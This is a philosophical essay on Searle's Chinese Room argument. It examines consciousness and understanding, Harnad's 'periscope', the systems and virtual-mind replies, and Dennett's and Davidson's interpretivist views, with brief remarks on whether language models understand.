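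The pen is a good example because seeing is an experience. It is less clear which experience distinguishes the thought that the man in Schank's story didn't eat the hamburger from the thought that he didn't pay for it. Bailey and Richards (2013) argue in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality* that we have reason to doubt that phenomenal character determines the content of any state other than perception. If they are right, Horgan's theory is weakest for the case Searle most needs it to explain, which is understanding a story in the Chinese Room.

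Reading a language you know feels different from reading one you don't, which gives Horgan some support. But this feeling is not a reliable sign of understanding. One pupil may feel that she has followed a proof until the teacher asks her for the next step, while another may feel lost and get the next step right. A defender of Horgan can say that the relevant experience is a grasp of the proof itself rather than a feeling of confidence. The teacher would still have to ask the pupil to do something to find out which she had.

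The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which experience and performance conflict. Somebody asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you say 12, but you consciously experienced hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If experience determines what you understood, you misunderstood the question and were lucky to get it right. If this happened with every question, you would misunderstand everything and never make a mistake that anyone could notice. Many people would rather say that you understood the questions and had strange experiences. Followers of Wittgenstein support this by pointing out that other people taught us to speak by attending to our responses, without access to our experiences.

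Searle can deny that such a case is possible. If brain processes cause experiences, someone whose brain is working out 5 + 7 in the usual way should have the experience that usually goes with it. But the experience might still contribute nothing to the answer. Daniel Tammet, who can recite thousands of digits of pi, reports seeing colours that reveal the next digit. Unconscious processes in his brain may produce both the digit and the colour. The experience of understanding a question could likewise accompany the process that answers it without being part of that process.

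### Toddlers, dogs and ChatGPT

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that we credit toddlers and dogs with a limited understanding of language without clearly attributing hidden conscious states to them. The objection is not strong as it stands, because most people who say a toddler understands "bedtime" also think the toddler is conscious.

But two beliefs can go together without one being part of the other. When an owner says that her dog understands "walk", she may just mean that he knows what is about to happen. In the 2025 survey, participants rated ChatGPT much higher for states such as knowing than for states such as happiness. Participants did not rate understanding, but the result suggests that people can attribute some mental states to something while doubting that it feels anything. Searle may therefore be wrong if he means that ordinary speakers attribute consciousness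 whenever they attribute understanding.

He could instead mean that understanding turns out to require consciousness, whatever people have in mind when they use the word, just as polio turned out to require a virus. Ordinary usage would then be no objection. But doctors could compare patients who had the virus with patients who had similar symptoms without it. Nobody has been able to make a similar comparison for consciousness and understanding, because we have no agreed cases of one without the other.

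If understanding requires consciousness, it is also much harder to judge whether language models understand. Training on human text gives us more reason to doubt a model's reports of feelings than its correct answers about a new story, but only if a system could understand the story without feeling anything. If Searle and Horgan are right that it couldn't, doubts about the model's feelings are also doubts about its understanding.

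### Zombies

If understanding requires consciousness, then zombies, which have no experiences, could talk exactly as we do and understand nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that, since we could not tell zombies from normal people, Searle's account implies that we can't tell who really understands English. It suggests that the distinction between those who understand and those who only seem to would make no difference.

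Searle thinks that brains cause consciousness and that anyone who exactly duplicated the causes could duplicate the effects, so he need not worry about zombies that are physically just like us. He only has to allow for zombies that work differently from us, such as a humanlike robot run by a program, and he thinks we could identify these by looking inside them. In his view, then, only someone who relied on behaviour alone would be unable to detect a lack of understanding.

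But looking inside helps only if we know which mechanisms produce understanding. Suppose Searle's Martians arrive, talk fluently and let us examine their unfamiliar brains. To find out whether those brains produce understanding, we would first need to know whether the Martians understand, and we would have to judge that mainly by how they talk and act. If that evidence is enough for Martians, Searle needs a reason why it isn't enough for a computer. He would say that the computer's behaviour comes from a program, which could run on almost anything, and he would have to rely on the Chinese Room again to show that programs are not enough for understanding.

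Research on human brains may eventually help. Some studies of anaesthesia suggest that people lose consciousness when the drugs disrupt connections and the flow of information within the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deeper in the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that it would help functionalists if consciousness turned out to depend on the flow of information, and help Searle if it depended on something more biological. But in patients the information always flows through living cells, so disrupting the flow can show that it matters, but not whether it would be enough without the cells.

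### Could understanding have evolved?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an argument against Searle that is much like Harnad's about natural selection. Searle allows that a system without understanding, even one made of water pipes and valves, could behave in ways as complex as a person's behavior. If creatures with and without understanding would behave alike in all circumstances, then predators, mates and fellow tribe members would treat them alike. Understanding would give no advantage, and it would be puzzling that it evolved.

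The encyclopedia illustrates the problem with a man who tells his robot companion how sad it is that the robot understands nothing. The robot agrees that an American philosopher proved this long ago, and suggests they return to discussing the unreliable narrator in Brontë's novels.

Searle, however, wrote that mental states, such as understanding, cause our behaviour. Something can cause an effect even if another thing could have caused it instead. Haemoglobin carries oxygen in our blood, for example, although an octopus uses a different protein, which contains copper. Natural selection favoured animals that could carry oxygen, and each kind did it with what its ancestors happened to have. Our ancestors may likewise have come to behave sensibly by understanding things because brains work that way, even if creatures run by programs would have done just as well.

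Critics can strengthen the objection with Searle's own example of water pipes that have the same pattern of activity as a Chinese speaker's neurons and produce the same answers. Whatever the brain has that the pipes lack therefore seems to make no difference to the answers. Searle can reply that consciousness is a feature of the brain processes that produce the answers, so we couldn't remove it and leave those processes as they are. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the same pattern has that feature in neurons but not in pipes.

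### Can something be real if nobody can detect it?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about future language models. If machines came to use language as well as people do in every context, and we accepted a thought experiment as proof that they did not really understand, we could not test for "real" understanding, and it would add nothing to the purposes for which we use language. That last claim goes too far, since someone who confides in a friend usually wants the friend to understand as well as to say the right things.

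Something can be real even if nobody can detect it. On the morning he died, Julius Caesar had either an odd or an even number of hairs on his head, and nobody will ever know which. Dretske gave the more useful example of counterfeit money. A forged note may be identical to a real one, so examining it would reveal nothing, but it is still a forgery because of where it came from. He thought that the states of an AI system would generally be counterfeits too, though his theory seems to allow a machine to have genuine ones if it learned in the right way.

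These examples refute the general claim that whatever we can't detect does not exist. They do less to show that two speakers who behave alike could differ in understanding. We know what it would be for Caesar to have had an odd number of hairs, or for a note to be a forgery, but people disagree about what the difference in understanding would be.

Searle and Dennett also disagree about whether science could study consciousness as Searle describes it. *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1993) explains that Searle thinks consciousness has a "subjective ontology", meaning it exists only as somebody's experience, and that normal science can accommodate this. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett objected that no scientific theory could be about consciousness of that kind. They disagreed in the same way about Darwin III, a computer simulation by the neuroscientist Gerald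 Edelman. Searle described it as weak AI, while Dennett reported that Edelman considered its intentionality as real as any on the planet.

Another person could have counted Caesar's hairs or watched the forger at work. But if understanding is a conscious state, as Searle came to believe, only whoever has or lacks it could witness it. In the Chinese Room, Searle takes that witness to be the man following the rules.

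## Does the man in the room know something outsiders cannot?

Harnad held that the only way to find out whether another body has a mind is to be that body, which is normally impossible. He thought Searle had found an exception. If a computer understands Chinese solely because of the program it runs, Searle can run the same program himself and see whether he understands Chinese.

Harnad edited *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* when it published the Chinese Room article. He was not impressed by the article and later wrote a critique of it. He then spent months on an internet discussion group rebutting what he thought were terrible arguments against Searle, though he had not set out to defend him. When he begged Searle to read the critique and see that they were opponents, Searle answered that they agreed on the essential point.

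### Searle's periscope

Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, called this way of looking into another mind "Searle's Periscope". He imagined a computer that can exchange letters in Chinese for a lifetime as well as any human pen-pal. Slightly simplified, his argument runs:

1. Suppose that understanding Chinese is a computational state, so that it consists in running the right program.
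2. A computational state does not depend on what runs the program, so anything that runs this program understands Chinese.
3. Searle can run the program by following its rules himself.
4. He would not understand Chinese, and he could truthfully tell us so.
5. So the supposition is false, and understanding Chinese does not consist in running the program.

The second step relies on the ordinary distinction between software and hardware. If a chess program can castle on one computer, it can castle on every computer that runs it. Philosophers who thought of the mind as a program liked this independence from hardware because it seemed to explain why mental states are so hard to find in the brain's physical parts. But it also makes Searle's report relevant to a machine he has never touched. The periscope works only for mental states that something is supposed to have purely because of its program.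 Searle could not use it to find out whether his neighbour is in pain, since he cannot put himself into the state of her brain.

Someone could object that a man is the wrong kind of thing to run the program, or that he would be far too slow. Harnad replied that anyone who makes the first objection gives up the second step, and so concedes that understanding depends on more than the program. He dismissed the second objection as speculation, since nobody has given a reason to expect understanding to appear above a certain speed. This is a good answer to people who think only the program matters. A functionalist such as Rey, who thinks a Chinese speaker must also perceive things and act on them, has a reason to care about speed, because someone who perceived and reacted that slowly would not be dealing with the world as we do. But he is then defending a different theory from the one in the first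 step.

### That computer over there

Besides drawing a conclusion about the theory, Searle wrote that Schank's computer understands nothing because it has "nothing more than I have in the case where I understand nothing".

Harnad was more careful in 1991, when he wrote that Searle still can't say whether "that computer over there" understands Chinese, and that it might, "just as surely as a stone might". Searle can say only that if the computer does understand, its program is not the reason.

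Harnad was right to be careful, because getting from "Searle does not understand" to "the computer does not understand" requires assuming that everything running the program understands the same things. That assumption came from the view that understanding is a computational state, which the argument refutes. Without that view, the computer might differ from Searle in some way that matters. Searle can reply that an ordinary computer has nothing besides its program that could plausibly produce understanding. That may be true, but it is a claim about hardware. The man in the room can't know it from his own experience and would have to support it as an outsider.

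Comparing the computer with a stone is misleading in one respect, because only the computer answers letters. Harnad could treat the two alike because he did not count behaviour as evidence of a mind. Hauser did, so he would say there is much better evidence of a mind in the computer than in the stone, whatever the man in the room reports.

Harnad also thought Searle had claimed too much in other ways. The argument shows only that computation can't be the whole of understanding, not that it plays no part. It also doesn't show that we must study the brain to find out what else is needed. And the periscope doesn't work on a machine that needs sensors as well as a program, such as one that could pass the Total Turing Test.

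### Could he understand without noticing?

The fourth step requires that if the man understood Chinese, he would know it. Failing to notice something doesn't generally prove that it is absent, so anyone who, like Hauser, refuses to rely on private experience will want a further argument to get from "I notice no understanding" to "there is no understanding".

Harnad admitted that Searle has no defence against the suggestion that the man understands Chinese unconsciously, but thought he didn't need one, because the suggestion changes what we mean by understanding. We are willing to say that someone knows a phone number if he can't recall it but his fingers can still dial it. But Harnad thought that someone who exchanged letters with a pen-pal for a lifetime without knowing what any of them said would be more like a sleepwalker. He added that it makes sense to speak of unconscious mental states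 only in something that is otherwise conscious. He recognised that the argument therefore works only if understanding a language is a conscious state.

The philosopher Paul Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. Harnad answered that the slow waves from the magnet are light, but their frequency is too low for the eye to detect. He argued that whether anyone can see the light makes no difference to physics, whereas experience is central to the mind. His answer seems to help Churchland, since it concedes that the light was there although nobody saw it. Harnad's argument requires that understanding cannot be present unnoticed, which someone who agrees with Churchland will deny.

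Searle does not have to rely on introspection, though. If we asked the man in English what the Chinese story was about, he would have no idea. In a 1980 commentary on Searle's article, Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher pointed out that a message in Chinese saying his house was on fire would not send him hurrying home. He might return a sensible reply in Chinese and go on sorting symbols. Someone who understood the message unconsciously would presumably at least feel uneasy. These failures make it very likely that the man does not understand Chinese, whatever we think about private experience.

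The man has less of an advantage over outsiders than he seems to have. Anyone who talks to him in English for a few minutes, including the readers outside, can find out that he doesn't understand Chinese, much as a teacher finds out that a pupil can only recite. Philosophers still dispute whether his failure to understand shows that there is no understanding in the room.

### Is the man the right one to ask?

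The man works with a ledger of rules, scratch paper and a store of Chinese symbols. Supporters of the Systems Reply say that the whole system understands Chinese and that he is only a part of it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think the example encourages us to focus on the wrong agent. Rey compared the man to a computer's central processing unit, the part that carries out the instructions. Discussing a version with many people, the philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out that we can't infer that a whole lacks understanding just because its parts lack it. Similarly, a string quartet can play in four-part harmony even though none of its members can do so alone.

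If this is right, Harnad's third step is false as it stands. The man does not run the program by himself, so his report covers only one part of what runs it.

Searle said he was somewhat embarrassed even to answer the systems reply, because he found it very implausible that a person who doesn't understand Chinese could understand it in combination with bits of paper. He also wrote in a letter, which Dennett quoted in The New York Review of Books, that all the paper in the world would add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett objected that Searle had misunderstood the reply, since nobody claims that the system gives the man himself any special power. Dennett is right, because Searle's remark counts against the system only if its understanding would have to come from the man's brain, and supporters of the reply deny that.

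In his better answer, Searle imagined that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the calculations in his head, and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside the man, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that the system can't understand it either, because the system is just a part of him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates this to a later view of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who held that a man with a failing memory can regain the ability to remember things by writing them in a notebook. If moving information out of the head can preserve an ability, moving it into the head should too. So if the man and his papers together understood Chinese, he should understand it himself once he has memorised the papers. Since he doesn't, perhaps the man and his papers never understood Chinese together.

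Memorising the program makes the Systems Reply harder to believe. But if the system is a part of the man, Searle has to argue that a part of someone can't understand what the person does not. Copeland compared the system to modules in our brains that solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls. Few cricketers could solve such equations or would know that anything in them was doing so. One may doubt that a brain literally solves equations when its owner catches a ball, but Searle still needs a reason to think that the man must share any understanding inside him.

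Searle considered the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one understanding English and the other Chinese, and answered that the two are "not even remotely alike". The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese subsystem knows only which squiggle follows which. He argued that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it passes the Turing test, and that the test itself is in dispute. He also warned that if input, output and a program in between were enough for thought, all sorts of things inside us that plainly have no thoughts would count as having them.

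Searle is right that we can't simply assume that passing the test proves understanding. But when he describes the Chinese subsystem, he describes what the man knows about the symbols, even writing "all he knows" as if the subsystem were the man. Someone who thinks the subsystem understands Chinese will agree that the man knows nothing about hamburgers in Chinese, but will ask how Searle knows that the same is true of the subsystem.

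### A program with two people in it

Supporters of the Virtual Mind Reply argue that the important question is whether running the program creates understanding at all, not whether the man or the whole system understands Chinese. If it does, the understanding may belong to a new mind distinct from both the man and the system, much as a character in a computer game is distinct from both the console and the game's program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this reply to two of the 1980 commentaries, one by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and one by Sloman and Croucher. Minsky supposed that the part of the man running the Chinese rules and the part hosting it would each have its own experiences, perhaps on different time scales.

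McCarthy had the same idea when he called the man Mr. Hyde and the process in his head Dr. Jekyll. He noted that Jekyll and Hyde take turns with the body in Robert Louis Stevenson's story, but in Searle's example Hyde runs the program that specifies Jekyll. The two would therefore exist at the same time, and we would have no reason to expect Hyde to know what Jekyll was thinking. In a 1989 paper, the philosopher Tim Maudlin wrote that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities".

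The philosopher David Cole developed the reply by asking what the room's conversations would be like. Schank's program answered only a few questions about what other people did in restaurants. A program that could pass an unrestricted Turing test would also have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?" Its answers would reflect none of Searle's memories, beliefs or wishes. He might be a tall man who had toast, while the Chinese answers described a short woman who had rice porridge. A different man following the same rules would give the same answers. Cole concluded that if anyone understands the Chinese, it is not the man.

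Cole imagined a single program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers express one set of memories and opinions and the Korean answers another, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. If there are minds behind the answers, there must be two, since one mind can't both know Korean and know none. The two minds can't both be the man, or both be the whole system, because they would then be the same mind. Cole argued that neither mind is identical with the man or the system.

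This is a problem for the original Systems Reply as well as for Searle. Someone who says that "the system" understands Chinese must also say that the same system both speaks fluent Korean and knows no Korean. It is clearer to say that the system supports two speakers.

But Cole's case shows whose understanding it would be, if there is any, without establishing that there is any. A novelist can write letters from two characters with different pasts, one of whom speaks no French while the other speaks only French, without creating two more minds. Characters in a computer game can also have different abilities, although most players don't suppose that they have minds. The comparison with the novelist is imperfect, since she understands both characters' letters, whereas nobody we have identified in the room understands the answers.

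### The man as an outsider

If a second mind might be present, the man can't tell from his own experience whether it is. Suppose a courier carries sealed letters in a language he can't read. We should believe him when he says he doesn't understand them, but this is no evidence that the person who wrote them doesn't. The man in the room is closer to the possible second mind than a courier is to a letter writer, because his own work produces the replies and, once he has memorised the program, that mind would be in his head. Still, he has no more access to its thoughts than the readers outside do, and he has less evidence to go on because they can read Chinese and he can't.

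We could also ask the room in Chinese whether it understands Chinese. A program that passed as a native speaker would answer yes. The man's "no" in English and this "yes" in Chinese would conflict only if the same person said both. The Chinese answer is as good as the man's if somebody is there to mean it, but otherwise it is only a string of symbols. We can't find out which it is by taking the answer at face value or by asking the man.

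So the other-minds problem returns for the case that Searle's periscope was supposed to solve. Everyone, including the man, has to rely on the answers and on what is known about how the program produces them to judge whether there is a second mind. The man's report still refutes the claim that whoever runs the program thereby comes to understand Chinese, which is how the first premise of Searle's argument describes strong AI. But a supporter of strong AI can claim instead that running the program creates somebody who understands Chinese, and the man's report doesn't refute that.

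### Is the second mind just an excuse?

Harnad thought people had invented the second mind only to save their theory. They had to believe that memorising a great many meaningless symbols would produce another conscious being in a man's head without his noticing. He remarked that such speculations could save even Creationism. He admitted that the Chinese Room Argument is not a proof, because such speculations are possible, but he called its conclusion the only plausible prediction based on what we know.

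He has a point, since nobody has ever acquired a second mind by learning a poem or the times tables. But these are poor guides to what would happen if someone memorised and ran a program as complicated as a speaker of Chinese, which no one could actually do. It is also not quite fair to call the second mind an afterthought. People who believe that running the right program is enough for understanding were already committed to there being understanding wherever the program ran. Searle's example runs it in someone who already has a mind. They may be wrong about programs, but given their theory, they ought to expect a second mind.

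Harnad had another explanation of why people find the second mind believable. The computer scientist Michael Dyer had defended a version of the second-mind idea in which the man has something like a multiple personality. Harnad (1990) replied in *Lost in the Hermeneutic Hall of Mirrors* by describing an illusion in which people read a meaning into something, such as tea leaves or a dream, and then defend their reading by finding more meaning in it. On this view, we have read Cole's Chinese speaker, with her own breakfast and opinions, into the symbols.

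The warning against reading meaning into things applies well to tea leaves, because another reader can find a completely different message in the same cup and nothing in the leaves rules it out. It is harder to interpret the room's answers however we like. If we ask the room's apparent speaker what she had for breakfast and then whether it was hot, the second answer has to fit the first, and a reader who had misunderstood would soon be confused by later answers. So something in the program must keep the answers consistent. Consistent answers alone don't show whether it is a mind or only a very good record of an imaginary person's life.

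Examples in which many people carry out a program together are older than the Chinese Room. In *The Game*, a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose used a similar example, in which the inhabitants of India carry out the program, to object to the idea of a second mind. He found it very implausible that carrying out a program would produce "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" that made no difference to the consciousness of the person doing it. He had a separate argument, based on Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems, that no computation could account for consciousness.

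The students' failure to notice anything unusual is weak evidence that the stadium as a whole doesn't understand Portuguese, even though most people will share his reaction to the example. We would expect them to notice nothing unusual even if it did. Cole made this point with an example about his own brain. He imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing, such as releasing chemicals onto its neighbours. Cole understands English, but the neurons would find it absurd that together they produced somebody who did, especially if they themselves thought only in Chinese.

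The example shows that those who do the work can be mistaken about what it produces. It doesn't show that Penrose is mistaken about India, since we know that neurons can produce a mind but don't know that people following rules can. According to the encyclopedia, Christian Kaernbach reported in 2005 that he had tested the virtual mind theory empirically, with negative results. But any such test needs an agreed sign that a second mind is present. Supporters of the theory will say that a separate mind need not produce a sign the host would notice, and if the sign is sensible conversation, Searle's supporters will say that a program could produce it without a mind. Cole can correct his neurons because he is the person they are wrong about. In the room, only the second mind could correct the man in this way, and it would have to do so in Chinese.

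## Is there a fact about understanding apart from how we interpret behaviour?

Searle and Cole disagree about whether there could be a second mind in the room, but both assume that there is a fact about it, which fluent answers in Chinese might fail to reveal. Interpretivists reject this assumption. They hold that having a mental state consists in being correctly interpretable as having it. If they are right, then once we have the best interpretation of everything the room does and would do, there is no further question about whether the room really has the mental states that this interpretation attributes to it.

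### Predicting a chess computer

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three ways of predicting what something will do. To predict a chess computer's moves, someone taking the "physical stance" calculates what the currents in its circuits will do. This would work in principle, but nobody could do it in time to play a game. Someone taking the "design stance" ignores the physics and predicts that the machine will behave as its designers intended. This is much easier, but it requires some knowledge of the design, and it fails if the machine is broken.

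An opponent who knows nothing about circuits or programs can take the "intentional stance":

1. Treat the computer as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe in its situation. It ought to know where the pieces are and, in Dennett's example, that taking your knight would lead to the loss of its rook.
3. Work out what it ought to want. It ought to want to win, and therefore to keep its rook.
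4. Predict that it will do what serves its goals best if its beliefs are true. So it won't take the knight.

Taking the intentional stance towards a chess player seldom lets us predict the exact move, but it rules out most of the legal moves, because usually only about half a dozen are reasonable.

Dennett wrote about belief and desire rather than understanding. A natural extension of his view is that something understands a story if we can best predict its answers and actions by crediting it with the right beliefs about what happened and why.

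### Lecterns and thermostats

Dennett claimed that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great detail is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". According to *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), such a thing is an intentional system "whatever its innards". Taken literally, this would include Block's lookup-table machine.

Dennett counted something as a believer only if interpreting it that way helps us predict what it will do. This excluded the lectern he was speaking from. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put. But we already knew that it would do nothing, and we made up the beliefs to fit.

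Dennett did not exclude thermostats, but he thought we could attribute very little to them. The same device could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its inner states are about heat only because somebody has connected it to a boiler. He then imagined giving it an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear so that we can tell it how cold we are, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each improvement makes it harder to move the device to another job without reorganising it, and more reasonable to say that its states are about the temperature of the room. Dennett thought there was "no magic moment" at which a thermostat would turn into something that really represents the world.

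His standard is therefore harder to meet than it first appears. A system that only exchanges sentences about restaurants is a little like the simple thermostat, because the same exchanges might work just as well if the symbols were about something else.

### Are the patterns real?

Dennett did not think that belief depends on who is looking. The philosopher Robert Nozick had suggested imagining Martians who could predict everything we do from physics alone. They would not need the intentional stance, so it might seem that from their point of view we have no beliefs. Dennett replied that the Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he ordered 500 shares in General Motors, but they would not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

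He added a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both watch Mrs Gardner learn by telephone that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss and will buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. This success would look like magic to the Martian, who reaches the same prediction by calculating the path of every particle involved, including those in the car's brakes when it narrowly avoids a collision five miles away.

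In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gave a more exact account of what makes a pattern real. He printed rectangles of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternated with ten white ones, and added random errors. Giving the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, giving the rule and listing the exceptions takes fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody ever finds that description.

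His larger example was the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells, each on or off, governed by one rule. At each tick of the clock, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Mathematicians have proved that a configuration of cells could work as a general-purpose computer, so it could play chess. Predicting such a configuration cell by cell would mean following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. Someone who recognised it as a chess player could instead predict what it would do by looking for White's best move. She would sometimes be wrong but would save an enormous amount of work.

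Nothing in the Game of Life is hidden, and one rule explains everything that happens. Yet describing the configuration as a chess player is still informative. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a complete account of a machine's mechanism leaves nothing to describe in terms of beliefs. It doesn't refute Searle, who can agree that the pattern exists and is useful but deny that having a belief consists in showing such a pattern.

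### Three claims about attribution

When people say that whether a machine understands "depends on how we interpret it", they may mean any of three things.

People who say that we attribute understanding by interpreting behaviour may mean that interpretation is how we find out whether someone or something understands. On this view, a correct attribution tracks a fact. Dennett compared attribution on this view to judging whether somebody has a virus, which is an objective matter inside the person that an observer can make good guesses about. Even the best interpretation of everything a machine would do could then be mistaken. Searle and the functionalists both accept that there is such a fact, but they disagree about what it is.

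Interpretivists hold that for a machine to have a mental state is for the best interpretation of its behaviour to attribute that state to it. The best interpretation is the one that makes the most sense of everything the machine does and would do. On this view, a hasty observer or even a whole society can be wrong to call a machine intelligent, but the best interpretation can't be wrong about the machine's mental states.

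Finally, they may mean that there is no fact to find. Attributing understanding may just be a useful way of talking, or we may have to decide how to use the word. Dennett took Richard Rorty to hold a view like this, and thought Rorty might say that our predictions about each other seem to succeed only because we encourage one another to think so. Dennett objected that this would put our ordinary psychology on a level with astrology, where people have got rich by selling predictions but never by betting on them.

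It is hard to tell whether Dennett was a realist about mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that on his view attributions are "purely instrumental", which suggests that they are only a useful way of talking. But in 1981 he called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", although he thought we could discern it only by taking the intentional stance. In 1991 he declined to say whether his view was a kind of realism. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how far he was committed to realism and proposes a stricter test, under which a physical system clearly has a pattern if a short computer program could interpret it as having that pattern.

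### What Davidson requires of a speaker

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) asked how someone could come to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts and what is going on at the time. But whether the speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither.

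Davidson's interpreter assumes that a speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about her surroundings, which philosophers call the principle of charity. If she accepts a sentence whenever it rains, the interpreter supposes that it means "it is raining" and that she believes this. He corrects his guesses as he hears more. Davidson held that what a fully informed interpreter could learn this way is all there is to know about what she means and believes.

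So fluent talk is not enough; the speaker must also have a largely coherent set of beliefs and respond to things in a world she shares with the interpreter. In a 1990 essay on the Turing test, Davidson objected that someone who sees only typed answers cannot tell what the machine's words are about, if they are about anything. He wanted to see more of what the machine did in the world, not to look inside it.

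Davidson also thought that a speaker needs the right history. Dretske took from him the example of an exact copy of you created by lightning in a swamp. Davidson held that the copy could not mean anything by "house", because it had never learned the word in the presence of houses. An interpretivist can therefore agree with Searle that the room's good Chinese doesn't show understanding. But Davidson would say the room lacks a history of dealing with hamburgers and restaurants, while Searle would say it lacks something that brains produce.

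### Can behaviour fit two interpretations?

W. V. Quine (1908–2000), who taught Davidson, doubted that behaviour settles what anyone means. In his best-known example, a rabbit runs past and a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai". A linguist would naturally translate the word as "rabbit", but he could also translate it as "undetached rabbit part" if he adjusted his translations of other words to suit, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of one. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything speakers would say and do and still be incompatible, with no fact about which was right.

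Simon and Eisenstadt cited Quine when they argued that attributing understanding to people always involves some uncertainty, but Quine's claim was stronger. We can be uncertain whether a pupil has understood because there is something to find out, whereas Quine thought no further discovery could decide between two rival translation manuals.

According to Dennett, Davidson found this harmless. The same temperature can be recorded as 32 degrees Fahrenheit or 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. Similarly, two interpretations may be two ways of recording the same thoughts.

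Dennett thought the comparison made the problem look too easy. He imagined Brown and Jones, who each have a good but imperfect interpretation of a woman called Ella. They usually agree, but sometimes they make different predictions, even about whether she will decide to kill herself. If she does, Brown seems to have been right. But Jones expected some mistakes and can count this as one, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted her dinner order. If both do equally well in the long run, and neither can learn from the other's successes, Dennett saw no deeper fact that would make one interpretation the true one.

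This is easier to accept about Ella's taste in food than about a decision to die, since most of us would say she either had decided or hadn't. Dennett admitted that the evidence just before the act would favour Brown, but answered that it would come from details both interpreters had agreed to ignore.

He also thought that radically different interpretations of the same person are hardly ever a problem in practice. He borrowed a comparison from McCarthy, who pointed out that the longer a coded message is, the less likely two unrelated ways of decoding it are to both make sense. People do so many different things that few interpretations fit everything they do. Far more interpretations fit a machine that only answers questions about restaurants.

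### Hurricanes, stomachs and walls

Searle thinks that the difference between things with minds and things without them must be intrinsic to those things. If it depended on the observer, anyone could decide to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. We could treat the food that enters and leaves a stomach as information, and call digestion thinking. Searle regards talk of what a thermostat "perceives" as metaphor. He asks readers to consider what it would take for a thermostat to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious.

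Dennett's answer to the hurricane example is that we can take the intentional stance towards anything, but whether it works isn't up to us. Supposing that a hurricane wants to reach Florida presumably helps us predict nothing that we couldn't predict more easily from a weather map. Dennett can also agree that no thermostat is superstitious, since he thought that a thermostat had hardly any beliefs. Searle's list shows how much a simple device lacks, but not that a much more complicated one would lack the same things.

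Searle distinguished the original, or intrinsic, intentionality of thoughts from the derived intentionality of sentences, which depends on people interpreting them. In the 1990s he applied a similar distinction to computation. He argued that the molecules in a wall move in so many ways that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, an early word processor, so we could interpret the wall as running WordStar. He concluded that things compute only relative to an observer. Since he held that understanding does not depend on an observer, he argued that it can't consist in computation.

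Block, Chalmers and the philosopher John Haugeland all rejected this argument. If you had pressed a different key, a computer running WordStar would have responded differently, as the program specifies, but nothing comparable is true of the wall. Someone who finds WordStar in the wall has chosen the pattern to fit what the molecules did anyway, much as we chose the lectern's beliefs. The objection is convincing, but it defends only the claim that computers really compute, not the claim that they understand anything.

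Other critics accept that intentionality is independent of interpretation but deny that it belongs only to minds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a photograph of Turing is about Turing even if a viewer mistakes him for someone else. A robot's sentence "I am now in the clock-room" may likewise be about that robot because of how the robot's location caused it. On this view, an interpretation is a hypothesis about what something is about, and it can be false. But a photograph understands nothing, so being about something in this way can't be enough for understanding.

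### Is all intentionality derived?

Dennett denied that there is any original intentionality in Searle's sense. According to the encyclopedia, he held that all intentionality, including our own, is derived, and that a machine can have it too.

In a 1987 essay, Dennett supported his view with a story about a robot. Suppose you want to sleep in a capsule until the twenty-fifth century, so you build a robot to keep the capsule safe. It must find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots for hundreds of years without your help. On Searle's view, the robot's goals are only derived, because it got them from you. But natural selection shaped human beings in a similar way, as bodies that preserve and pass on genes. Dennett argued that if the robot's goals are not really its own because of where they came from, then neither are ours.

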